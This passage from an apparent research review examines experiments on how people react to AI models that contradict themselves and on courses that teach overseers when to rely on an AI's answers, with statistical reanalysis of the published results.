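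Conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23), a small effect. Some participants dismissed the AI altogether, and one asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others thought its reasoning was sound even though its conclusions differed. Several wrongly thought that the AI had looked up bad information or become confused by conflicting sources, when the real cause was random variation in the model's output.

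Contradiction also raised scores on the reading test by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20). Participants said the conflict made them stop and read more closely. This benefit is uncertain, because people who read consistent and conflicting passages had similar raw scores. The advantage appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right and whether a wrong one came first. It was clear with two passages and absent with three. The test also measured more than reading. One of its three questions asked for the main answer, and people who had read only correct passages did much better on it. Answers were evidently marked against the truth, so people who accurately reported a wrong passage lost marks.

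The table shows how many of the people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer. These are the most useful numbers for overseers. For conflicting passages, the table counts only people who read three passages, and the AI's answer is the one that two of the three gave.

| Passages | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
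| Two against one | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

Nearly everyone gave up their own answer when the passages agreed, whether or not they should have. More people kept their answer when the passages conflicted, but they resisted a correct majority about as often as a wrong one. Reliance fell by 24 points where it was useful and by 26 where it was harmful, which looks like general caution. People's ability to tell these two cases apart, measured by d′, stayed close to zero (0.07 with conflicting passages).

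The counts are small, especially the 16. The difference between 71% and 69% has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the data are consistent with a fair amount of discrimination in either direction. The evidence for the fall in switching is stronger, at more than three standard errors. Among people who read three passages, the fall is 20 points instead of 24, which is slightly more than two standard errors. The columns also contain different kinds of people, since those in the right-hand column knew or guessed the correct answer beforehand and so may have had better reasons to resist.

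A little probability helps in judging how cautious people should have been. Suppose that on this question the model names the right country with probability p each time and otherwise names the one wrong alternative. Three runs produce two right answers and one wrong one with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the reverse with probability 3p(1 − p)². Given a two-to-one split, the majority is therefore right with probability

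p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p.

A two-to-one majority is exactly as dependable as a single answer. Yet participants switched to a single passage's answer in 14 of 15 cases and to a two-to-one majority in only 38 of 54. Some of this difference may be sensible, because a split vote suggests that the model is unreliable on that question, which a single passage cannot reveal. But this means that participants who read a single passage were relying on an equally unreliable answer without knowing it.

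Two passages with opposite answers come closest to an inconsistent pair, but neither answer has a majority, so Lee and colleagues could not calculate a switching rate for them. The experiment also ended after one question, so it did not test whether participants who had seen the AI name both countries would treat its next answer differently.

Lee and colleagues resampled their data to estimate how their results would change for models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Showing several passages lowered the AI's perceived capacity throughout this range. With two passages, the drop shrank as the model improved, presumably because contradictions became rare, but with three it hardly shrank. They recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. A course built on contradictions would face a similar trade-off, since a general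 fall in reliance does more harm when the model is more accurate.

### Contradictions inside one answer

A model can also contradict itself within a single response. These cases are less like inconsistent pairs because they involve only one input, but they have allowed researchers to use many more questions to test how contradictions affect people's reliance on a model.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when a participant asked again or challenged it. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. When participants retried the same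 questions with suggested follow-up prompts, they kept their final answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other 3. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and others said they were less confident because its answer had changed.

Kim and colleagues then gave 308 US adults eight hard two-choice questions, each with a response from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants received no feedback. Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

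There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the researchers found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had produced rather than assigning them at random, so the effect is based on three questions and could partly reflect how people react to those topics. Second, the contradictions revealed the correct answers. One response asserted that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Those figures put Brazil's share at about half, so a reader who does the division learns both that Theta is unreliable and that the answer is no. The other two responses also included facts that refuted their own conclusions.

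More importantly, none of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment could not show whether people would also have rejected a right answer whose explanation contradicted itself. The experiment also does not show how well contradictions predict errors in ordinary use. Three explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, but Kim and colleagues obtained those explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, which is a good way to make a model contradict facts it would otherwise state correctly.

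Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled this gap in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In August 2025 they gave eight questions from the same collection to 604 US adults, none of whom used language models more than about twice a week. Each participant saw two responses of each kind: correct and consistent, correct and contradictory, wrong and consistent, and wrong and contradictory. One correct but contradictory response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then said that the government had completely banned diving there, and then described the licensed tours.

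People agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. They also spent about 20 seconds longer on the contradictory ones and wanted to ask a follow-up question 43% of the time, up from 22%. None of this made them more accurate. They answered 45.1% of questions correctly when Theta was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself. (The main text of the paper lists accuracy among the measures that consistency affected, but the statistics in its appendix show no effect, with p = 0.90.)

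These figures also reveal roughly how people treated right and wrong responses. Because half of the responses were right, the share of questions that people answered correctly is the average of two numbers: the share of right responses they agreed with and the share of wrong responses they disagreed with. For consistent responses, 85% agreement and 45% accuracy are possible only if people agreed with about 80% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. For contradictory responses, the corresponding figures are about 57% and 67%. Agreement fell by some 23 points for both. (People favoured the wrong responses throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

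Participants seemed to distrust contradictory responses whether or not they were right, but remained willing to accept consistent responses from the same AI. Whether this is wise depends on how often contradictory responses are wrong. Chen and colleagues made half of them wrong, the same share as for consistent responses, so a contradiction was no evidence of whether an answer was right. People who lowered their agreement equally for right and wrong responses were therefore bound to gain as much from doubting wrong answers as they lost from doubting right ones.

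The balance would differ outside such an experiment. On a two-choice question, rejecting the model's answer means giving the other one. Suppose a share r of a model's contradictory responses are right, and people's agreement with all of them falls by 23 points. Out of every 100 such responses, people then lose 23r correct answers and gain 23(1 − r), a net change of 23(1 − 2r). They gain about 14 correct answers if only 20% of the contradictory responses are right, but lose about 9 if 69% are right, which was roughly one vision model's accuracy on questions where small changes could alter its answer. Contradictory responses can therefore be mostly correct even if a contradiction makes an error more likely. An overseer can do better than switching answers if she can work out the right one herself, but she also needs to know r to decide how many contradictory outputs are worth checking.

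Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether videos about language models change how people use them. Before the questions, three quarters of the participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The videos made no difference to overall reliance, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But the machine video, which explained how a model mechanically generates text, made people react more strongly to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants.

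A few minutes of explanation made participants more cautious about contradictory responses without making them less willing to accept the others, which is encouraging for course designers. The improvement was modest, though, and because contradictions did not predict errors in this experiment, there was no reason to expect the extra caution to produce better answers. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

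### Arguments for both sides and disagreeing advisers

Researchers can get a model to give conflicting answers by asking for them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check 20 claims each, half true and half false. One group of 16 saw only the claims and judged 59% of them correctly. Another group also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict 78% of the time, and judged 74% correctly. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, that group's accuracy fell to 35%, while people without help scored 49% on such claims.

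For another group, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, and showed the two arguments side by side. This significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but it did not make people significantly more accurate than a group that read Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia group scored 73% and took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read ChatGPT's single explanation. With 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

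*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a newer test of the same idea. The researchers chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that their participants, high school graduates, could follow but probably not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The researchers compared five groups of 25, four of which appear in the table. The acceptance rate for wrong answers and d′ follow from the published accuracy figures if exactly half of the judgements in each group were of wrong answers.

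| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column doesn't support this, because people who saw the model's full reasoning told them apart just as well. They were more willing to accept answers, both right and wrong. By contrast, people who saw two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw nothing, which is what a good course should produce. But each d′ in the table has a standard error of nearly 0.2, and the improvement from 0.19 to 0.54 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it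 may be chance.

A model that argues both sides on request is following instructions, so an overseer can't judge from this how stable its answers are. These experiments are relevant mainly because they put people in the same position as overseers who see an inconsistent pair, with two incompatible answers and no authority to tell them which is right. The results suggest that this makes people less ready to believe the answers they are given and perhaps slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

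Two 2026 studies looked at disagreement among several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people who got advice from panels of AIs conformed to unanimous panels and relied on them too much, but relied more on themselves when a minority of the panel dissented. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of teams answering questions with AI help, shows a drawback of this self-reliance. Teams under-relied on the AIs much less when the AIs agreed, and switching to the AIs' shared answer usually served them well. When the AIs disagreed, under-reliance rose. As in the experiments with a single model, disagreement reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Someone with several advisers can at least learn which of them to prefer, but an overseer of one inconsistent model has to learn when to believe it.

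### How close these experiments come to training on pairs

A direct test would have overseers study inconsistent and stable pairs from one model, then accept or reject its outputs on new cases, only some of which resembled the inconsistent pairs. It would compare these overseers with others who had studied the same inputs without seeing any contradiction. None of the experiments above did all of this. Ventura and colleagues showed people the most similar material, but they measured only trust, and their new cases gave participants little chance to apply what they had learned. The other experiments measured decisions or judgements about the same question on which people had seen the contradiction. The experiments described next train people on selected successes and failures and test their decisions on new cases, but their examples are not pairs.

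| Experiment | What conflicted | New cases afterwards? | What the researchers measured | How close to training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventura and colleagues | Predictions for the same lesion before and after a distortion | Yes, 15 | Trust ratings and estimated accuracy | Closest in materials, but no decisions |
| Lee and colleagues | Two or three answers to an identical question | No | Perceived capacity, reading test, switching to the AI's answer | Fairly close in materials, but only one question |
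| Chen and colleagues | Statements within one response, right or wrong | No | Agreement with the response, accuracy | Moderate: a controlled test of reactions to contradiction |
| Kim and colleagues | Statements within one response, wrong answers only | No | Agreement with the response, accuracy | Moderate to distant: not randomised |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against an answer, on request | No | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | Distant |
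| Si and colleagues | Arguments for and against a claim, on request | No | Accuracy, over-reliance | Distant |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Advice from different AIs | No | Reliance, accuracy | Distant: no single model contradicts itself |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Answers from different AIs | No | Switching, under-reliance, accuracy | Distant: no single model contradicts itself |

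## Experiments that trained people on selected successes and failures

Trainers can also teach with single cases, both ones the AI gets right and ones it gets wrong. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues created two courses of this kind and proposed a mathematical model of what people learn from each example. They did not design the model for inconsistent pairs, but it helps explain why some failures are much easier to teach than others.

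### How a learner might generalise from an example

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, divide every decision into two steps. The person first decides whether to use the AI's answer and, if not, works out her own. They call the rule she follows in the first step her rejector. It is a formal version of a mental model, since it determines which of the AI's answers she doubts.

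Before the course, a learner has only a prior rule, such as handing a question to the AI whenever she thinks she will probably get it wrong. Each example in the course adds a local rule, either "use the AI here" or "answer this yourself", which she applies to any new case she considers similar enough to the example. Mozannar and colleagues represent her limit on similarity as a radius around the example. A learner with a wide radius might apply a lesson about one opera question to all music questions, while a learner with a narrow radius would apply it only to other opera questions.

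When a new case lies within the radius of several examples, the learner adds up its similarity to the examples from which she learned to use the AI, does the same for those from which she learned to answer herself, and follows the larger sum. For instance, if the case has a similarity of 0.9 to one example of using the AI, and similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to two examples of answering herself, the sums are 0.9 and 0.8, so she uses the AI. If no example is close enough, she returns to her prior rule.

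To choose the examples, a trainer needs a set of cases with known answers, the AI's answer to each, and an estimate of how often the learner would get each one wrong. A computer uses these to work out which cases the learner should use the AI for. It then tries every case as the first example, with every possible radius, and keeps the combination that would prevent the most errors. It searches the same way for a second example, given the first, and so on. In the version that Mozannar and colleagues used with people, all the known cases within an example's radius must call for the same choice. They proved that, under this condition, the method prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the errors that the best set of the same size would prevent.

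The proof assumes that learners generalise exactly as described in the model, so the researchers also simulated learners under less favourable conditions. In one simulation, the learners were more accurate than the AI but left too many decisions to it. Without training, they were 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy, and 30 examples cut this shortfall to 6.4 points. When the computer chose the examples without knowing where the learners made errors, the shortfall was 13.5 points, which meant losing about two thirds of the benefit. The usual searches for inconsistent pairs examine only the AI, so a trainer cannot use them to find where the overseer would do better herself.

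### Testing the course on crowdworkers

The researchers tried the course on questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. They first analysed one of the best real models for this task, but its errors formed only a few small regions. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as politics, music and soccer, and always wrong on the others.

Fifty crowdworkers took the course, which had nine examples, each from a different topic. For each example, the learner answered the question and then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have used the AI. Next she saw two contrasting cases that marked the limits of the region, along with words typical of it. Finally she wrote down a lesson in her own words. Afterwards she answered 15 new questions without feedback, with her lessons still on the screen. For each question,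 she could type an answer or let the AI answer for her, but she could not see the AI's answer before choosing.

Another 50 people did not take the course but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave them an advantage. The score in the table gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and reliance rates, given that the AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions and its wrong answers earned no credit.

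| Group | Score (of 100) | Right AI answers used | Wrong AI answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course, but saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 61% | 39% |
| Took the course (all 50) | 58.2 | 60% | 51% |
| Took it and wrote accurate lessons (25) | 62.8 | 61% | 47% |
| Took it and wrote inaccurate lessons (25) | 53.5 | 63% | 55% |

Half of the learners wrote accurate lessons, meaning they named the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Of the rest, 14 described the type of question or made the topic too broad or too narrow, for instance by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a third group, which studied 18 examples chosen by an older method and saw no contrasting cases, only 14 of 50 learners wrote accurate lessons.

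People who wrote accurate lessons scored 9 points higher than those who did not. But this comparison is not randomised, and careful readers would probably have written better lessons and answered more questions correctly anyway. About two thirds of the gap came from questions that people answered themselves, on which those who wrote accurate lessons scored 74 and the others 61, which fits this explanation. The randomised comparison, between everyone who took the course and everyone who did not, shows almost no difference in score. This is a mildly good result for the course, since the people who took it could not see the AI's answers.

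The last column shows that even people who had correctly written down where the AI failed, and could reread their notes, let it answer 47% of the questions it was bound to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues noticed that people often did not follow their own lessons. Some may not have recognised a question's topic, and others may have had no better answer to give. This AI failed on whole topics and nowhere else, so a real AI's failures would normally be harder to learn.

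### Finding and describing weak regions

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software describe the regions, because half of the learners could not do so themselves. They also switched to real models. Their method starts with a record of what people decide alone and when, before training, they use the AI. Software represents every case as a point in space, with similar cases close together, and searches for a region in which people would make fewer errors if they always used the AI or always ignored it. The region must be neither tiny nor huge, most of its cases must call for the same choice, and making that choice throughout the region must prevent a minimum number of errors. The software then looks for another region where a single choice would prevent some of the remaining errors.

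A language model next describes the region in words, using 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. In one example, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather, but not the absence of cars. The software then found the outside case that best fitted this description, a busy city street at night, and the inside case that fitted it worst. It gave both to the language model and asked for a new description. After two rounds, the description included "uncongested". In a separate test, the inside pictures all contained an apple. The language model described them as "fruit" when it saw only those pictures and as "apple" when it also saw outside ones. Across many such sets, the outside cases improved the descriptions on every measure, though mostly by less than the margin of error.

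Before the lessons, everyone read a "human–AI card", a summary of what the AI takes as input, how it was developed and how accurate it is. For a model that detects traffic lights in blurred pictures, the card gave an overall accuracy of 78%, compared with 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of picture, such as 86% on those with no traffic light and 62% on those with one to four. The card therefore gave learners base rates, which they could not work out from a set of inconsistent pairs. In each lesson, the learner judged a picture, saw whether she and the AI were right, and browsed other pictures from the same region, along with a description of the region and a recommendation. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

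The researchers separately tested live recommendations, which appeared during the task whenever a case fell inside a known region. The second task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5. Each training condition had about 50 participants, and the standard errors for people working with the AI are 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

| Condition | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
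|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI and the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain after correction for testing several conditions (p = 0.042). People who took the lessons also beat the AI alone, which people working with an AI often fail to do. They used the button for accepting the AI's answer on 25.5% of pictures, up from 16.5% without lessons, so learning where the AI fails seems to have made them use it more. This is some of the best evidence that showing people an AI's failures doesn't inevitably make them distrust everything it says. But the lessons also taught people where the AI does well, which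 a set made up only of inconsistent pairs would not do.

It is less clear which part of the course helped. A simpler version, with practice cases from another region-finding method and no descriptions, produced 80.4%. The two courses differed by 2.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference, so the descriptions may have contributed little. Live recommendations alone did about as well as the lessons, and combining the two brought no further improvement.

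Neither the lessons nor the recommendations helped on exam questions, and recommendations alone may have done harm. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people were 20 points less accurate than the AI on this task, so they had little to gain by ignoring it. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included warnings that the answer was uncertain, so people already had a cue for when to be careful.

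### Why lessons about a language model failed

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the exam-question course had failed. They began by asking whether the model had any weak regions worth teaching, which they judged by two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

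The blurred photographs in the earlier example included 50 of the model's 100 errors, along with 50 right answers, so their coverage is 50% and their error ratio is 1. A group with low coverage is hardly worth learners' time, and one with a low error ratio would lead them to doubt too many right answers.

Stringham and colleagues considered a group of cases worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three wrong. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that trainers will find fewer large groups of this kind as models improve. The remaining errors may be too scattered to summarise in a few lessons.

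GPT-3.5 had teachable weaknesses on the exam questions, so a lack of them cannot explain why the course failed. But the descriptions seem to have been a problem. Stringham and colleagues compared automatically written descriptions with the known weak groups and had a language model score each match from 1 to 5. The 2023 method averaged no more than 3.25 in any setting, a "moderate" match. Giving GPT-4o a list of the errors and asking what they had in common usually worked better, averaging up to 4.5.

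The outcome measure may also have hidden some learning, because a person who knows that the AI will fail on a question may not have a better answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the course with 20 people, mostly language-technology doctoral students and their friends, and asked only whether they would use the AI on each question. Eighteen of the 20 became more accurate at anticipating the AI's successes and failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

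This is encouraging for overseers who can pass a doubtful output to someone else. But people answered the same 20 questions before and after the course, and there was no untrained group to compare them with, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. If the AI failed on most of the questions, people would also have scored higher just by becoming warier of the AI on every question.

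The results by subject show that people can apply a lesson too broadly. Accuracy on questions about global facts rose from 13% to 87%, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that people matched these questions to descriptions that did not really apply, which in Mozannar's terms means setting too wide a radius.

Other recent experiments gave people experience with an AI instead of lessons about it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people practised with an AI's confidence signals for 50 trials and improved in accuracy, discrimination and calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people's calibration improved only after they trained with the worse-calibrated of two sets of AI probabilities, and their discrimination improved little or not at all. Training can make people's confidence more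 realistic on average without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. Confidence signals also have an advantage over most lessons about failures, because the learner sees one on every new case and does not have to work out which lesson applies. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues found that people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors, but left open whether people can learn an uneven pattern of errors.

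### Showing similar cases side by side

Some researchers have shown people a case with its nearest neighbours, the cases most similar to it by some measure, and let them draw their own lessons. The layout resembles that of an inconsistent pair, but the neighbours are different inputs, so their answers can differ for good reasons.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. Everyone judged three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block. In the second and third blocks, one of the two conditions added the four photographs most similar according to the classifier's internal features.

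| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without neighbours (of 20) | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct predictions with neighbours from the second block on (of 20) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The neighbours clearly helped by the third block. But someone who always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. People with neighbours barely beat that score, and people without them fell below it. Even after 40 photographs with feedback, people without neighbours lost more by doubting right answers than they gained by spotting wrong ones. Seeing errors had taught them that the classifier sometimes fails, but hadn't taught them to tell which photographs it would get wrong.

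The neighbours were useful when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and misleading when few did. They also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. People who saw no neighbours labelled about 98% of the photographs correctly, while those who saw them labelled only 92% to 93% correctly in the last two blocks. On one photograph, accuracy fell from 99% to 56%. This is a serious side effect for an overseer, whose main use is to recognise the classifier's errors. A course might avoid it by showing similar cases before the task instead of during it.

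Showing people similar training examples can also make a model's error look reasonable. In two experiments, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people a program's readings of handwritten digits. Some participants also saw the three most similar digits from the program's training data. If the program had read a 6 as a 0, for example, they might see three zeros that looked like that 6. On a scale from 1 to 5, these participants rated wrong readings as slightly more correct than the other participants did, at 1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. The examples did not change ratings of correct readings.

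The effect was small, because people still knew that the readings were wrong, but it was the opposite of what overseer training should produce. The neighbours made each error easier to understand but did not change how trustworthy the program seemed overall, which depended on how many errors people saw.

Ford and colleagues did not ask anyone to decide whether to rely on the program, but *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study that did. People without special expertise made decisions with AI advice on two tasks, one using tables of data and the other using text. Nearest-neighbour examples were the only form of explanation that improved people's overall performance on either task. This result may be better than Ford's because reading a digit is so easy that the examples could only make the program's errors seem more excusable, while on harder tasks they gave people new evidence.

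### Examples that correct a learner's expectations

People often initially assume that an AI sees things as they do. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried to correct this assumption in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Bayesian teaching uses a model of the learner to prioritize the examples most likely to lead that simulated learner to the intended conclusion. In this study, the intended conclusion was the image classifier's decision, even when that decision was wrong.

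Participants saw a picture, such as a barn with a weathervane, and predicted which of two labels the classifier had given it. One group of 76 saw only the picture, while another group of 66 also saw two example pictures for each label and maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier. Nobody learned whether their predictions were correct. The people who saw only the picture mostly predicted the true label, as they would if they assumed the classifier agreed with them. They correctly predicted 85.3% of the classifier's right answers but only 32.5% of its errors. The group that also saw the examples and maps correctly predicted 78.9% of the right answers and 44.0% of the errors.

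The help hardly changed d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. Without help, people expected the classifier to be right on 85% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.60. With help, the rates were 79% and 56%, which gives a d′ of 0.65. People spotted more errors with help, but they also doubted more right answers. The help seems mainly to have persuaded them that the classifier errs more often than they had assumed, without making them much better at recognising when.

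Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier errs. Help raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 11.4 points on the classifier's errors and lowered it by 6.4 points on its right answers, so overall accuracy improves only if the classifier is wrong on more than 36% of cases. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55% because Yang and colleagues had included twice as many errors as right answers. With a classifier that is right nine times in ten, the same changes would lower people's overall accuracy from 80% to about 75%.

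The improvement in predicting the classifier's errors came from the maps. Carefully chosen examples helped people predict its right answers better than random examples did, but had no clear effect on how well they predicted its errors. Examples were most useful for categories that people did not know well, such as two similar breeds of terrier, while maps were most useful for familiar ones. An experienced overseer might therefore gain little from more examples of things she already recognises.

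The help appeared next to each test picture, so this was not a training course. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) came closer to one. Its 100 participants studied 20 examples, each with a map and the classifier's label, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new pictures. Half of the participants studied examples chosen by Bayesian teaching. The other half studied examples chosen to fill gaps in a particular learner's knowledge, with priority given to pictures that the learner would confidently label differently from the classifier.

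Rong and colleagues base this choice on a finding from psychology that people learn more from a correction if they were confident in their mistake. On road signs, the tailored examples made people 11.5% more accurate at predicting the classifier. On birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. The tailored group predicted more of the classifier's errors (46.3% against 40.3%), so if the overall scores were the same, it must have been slightly worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers. The tailoring was also less personal than it sounds, because everyone first studied the same two classes to match their knowledge to a simulated learner's.

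Surprise could also make an inconsistent pair easier to remember. A learner who confidently expects a classifier to give the same verdict on two photographs of the same lesion will probably remember that it gave different ones. But she will not know from this which of its verdicts on other photographs to doubt.

### Health professionals

Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tested nearest-neighbour onboarding with 16 therapists. The therapists watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and judged the quality of the movement, first alone and then with an AI's assessment. The onboarding let them explore a map of similar patients, which showed how the AI had performed on each and how much human therapists had agreed. Each therapist worked on eight cases with this map and eight without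 it, and the AI was wrong on half of the cases.

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the therapists' accuracy score by 11 points without the map and by 7 points with it. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of less over-reliance. However, the two groups of cases were not equally easy. Before seeing any advice, the therapists scored 79 on the cases without the map and 86 on those with it. This 7-point difference is larger than the 4-point benefit the map seems to have had.

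Therapists made the right decision about as often with the map (89.6%) as without it (88.9%), a difference of about one decision in the whole experiment. (The paper's discussion gives a difference of 2.7 points, but its table gives 0.7.) The therapists worked faster with the map, taking 45 seconds per case instead of 60. The experiment was too small to show whether example-based onboarding improves professionals' reliance, but it does show that they can fit the onboarding into their work.

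### Why a region is easier to teach than an isolated flip

A weak region gives the learner something to recognise in a new case, such as a topic, a kind of road or a type of question, but an inconsistent pair may not. Suppose a trainer uses Mozannar's model to choose examples, and the candidates include both photographs of the rotated melanoma. A dermatologist should accept the classifier's verdict on one photograph and rely on her own on the other, assuming she would recognise the melanoma. The photographs are nearly identical, so the radius around each has to be very small to exclude the other. Neither lesson then covers much beyond its own photograph, and the model would select other examples that prevent more errors.

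A real learner might set a wider radius, but then any new lesson about a lesion would draw on both photographs almost equally. If the similarities were 0.80 and 0.79, for example, the two opposite lessons would nearly cancel out, and her decision would depend on a difference too small for her to notice. Many people would probably conclude that they should be careful with this classifier, but the model has no third rule of that kind. Distrusting the classifier in general could therefore be a natural response to a pair from which they can learn nothing more specific.

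A contradictory pair is more likely to work as a teaching example if it comes from a region where the model is usually wrong. For example, if a classifier gets most blurred photographs wrong, then in a pair of blurred photographs its error is typical and its right answer is an exception. Mozannar's 2023 method allows for such exceptions because it requires only that most cases in a region call for the same choice, so the pair can still illustrate the lesson for that region.

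A pair can also show where a region ends, as the contrasting cases did in Mozannar's first course. The reworded questions about chest X-rays are good candidates for this if the phrasing that changed the model's answers also leads to errors on other X-rays.

A trainer with a few hundred inconsistent pairs could therefore group them by visible features, then measure the model's coverage and error ratio for each feature on ordinary inputs. Pairs from groups with high values would be worth teaching, together with cases from outside the group. The trainer should also check that learners can tell which new cases belong to the group, because half of Mozannar's first learners could not name topics as plain as music and soccer, and Stringham's participants applied correct-sounding descriptions to the wrong subjects. Pairs that share no visible feature are better left out of lessons on which outputs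 to doubt.

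## Experiments on predicting a model's answer to an altered input

An overseer who has learned something specific from inconsistent pairs should be able to predict when a small change to an input would change the model's answer. If she can tell that rotating the photograph or rewording the question would have changed the answer, she has a good reason to check the one she got. Predicting the model's answer to the original input is of little use in itself, because she normally has that answer already.

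Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input. Most tests of it measure whether explanations improve the predictions, so they are only indirectly relevant to training people on pairs of contradictory answers. The tests also often edit the input in ways that change its meaning, and many recent studies use another language model as the predictor instead of a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model predictor can bypass the explanation, in which case its score is a poor guide to what a human reader would learn.

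### Forward and counterfactual tests

In a forward test, a person studies some of the model's past answers and then predicts its answers to new inputs. In a counterfactual test, she sees one input with the model's answer and predicts the answer to an altered version of that input.

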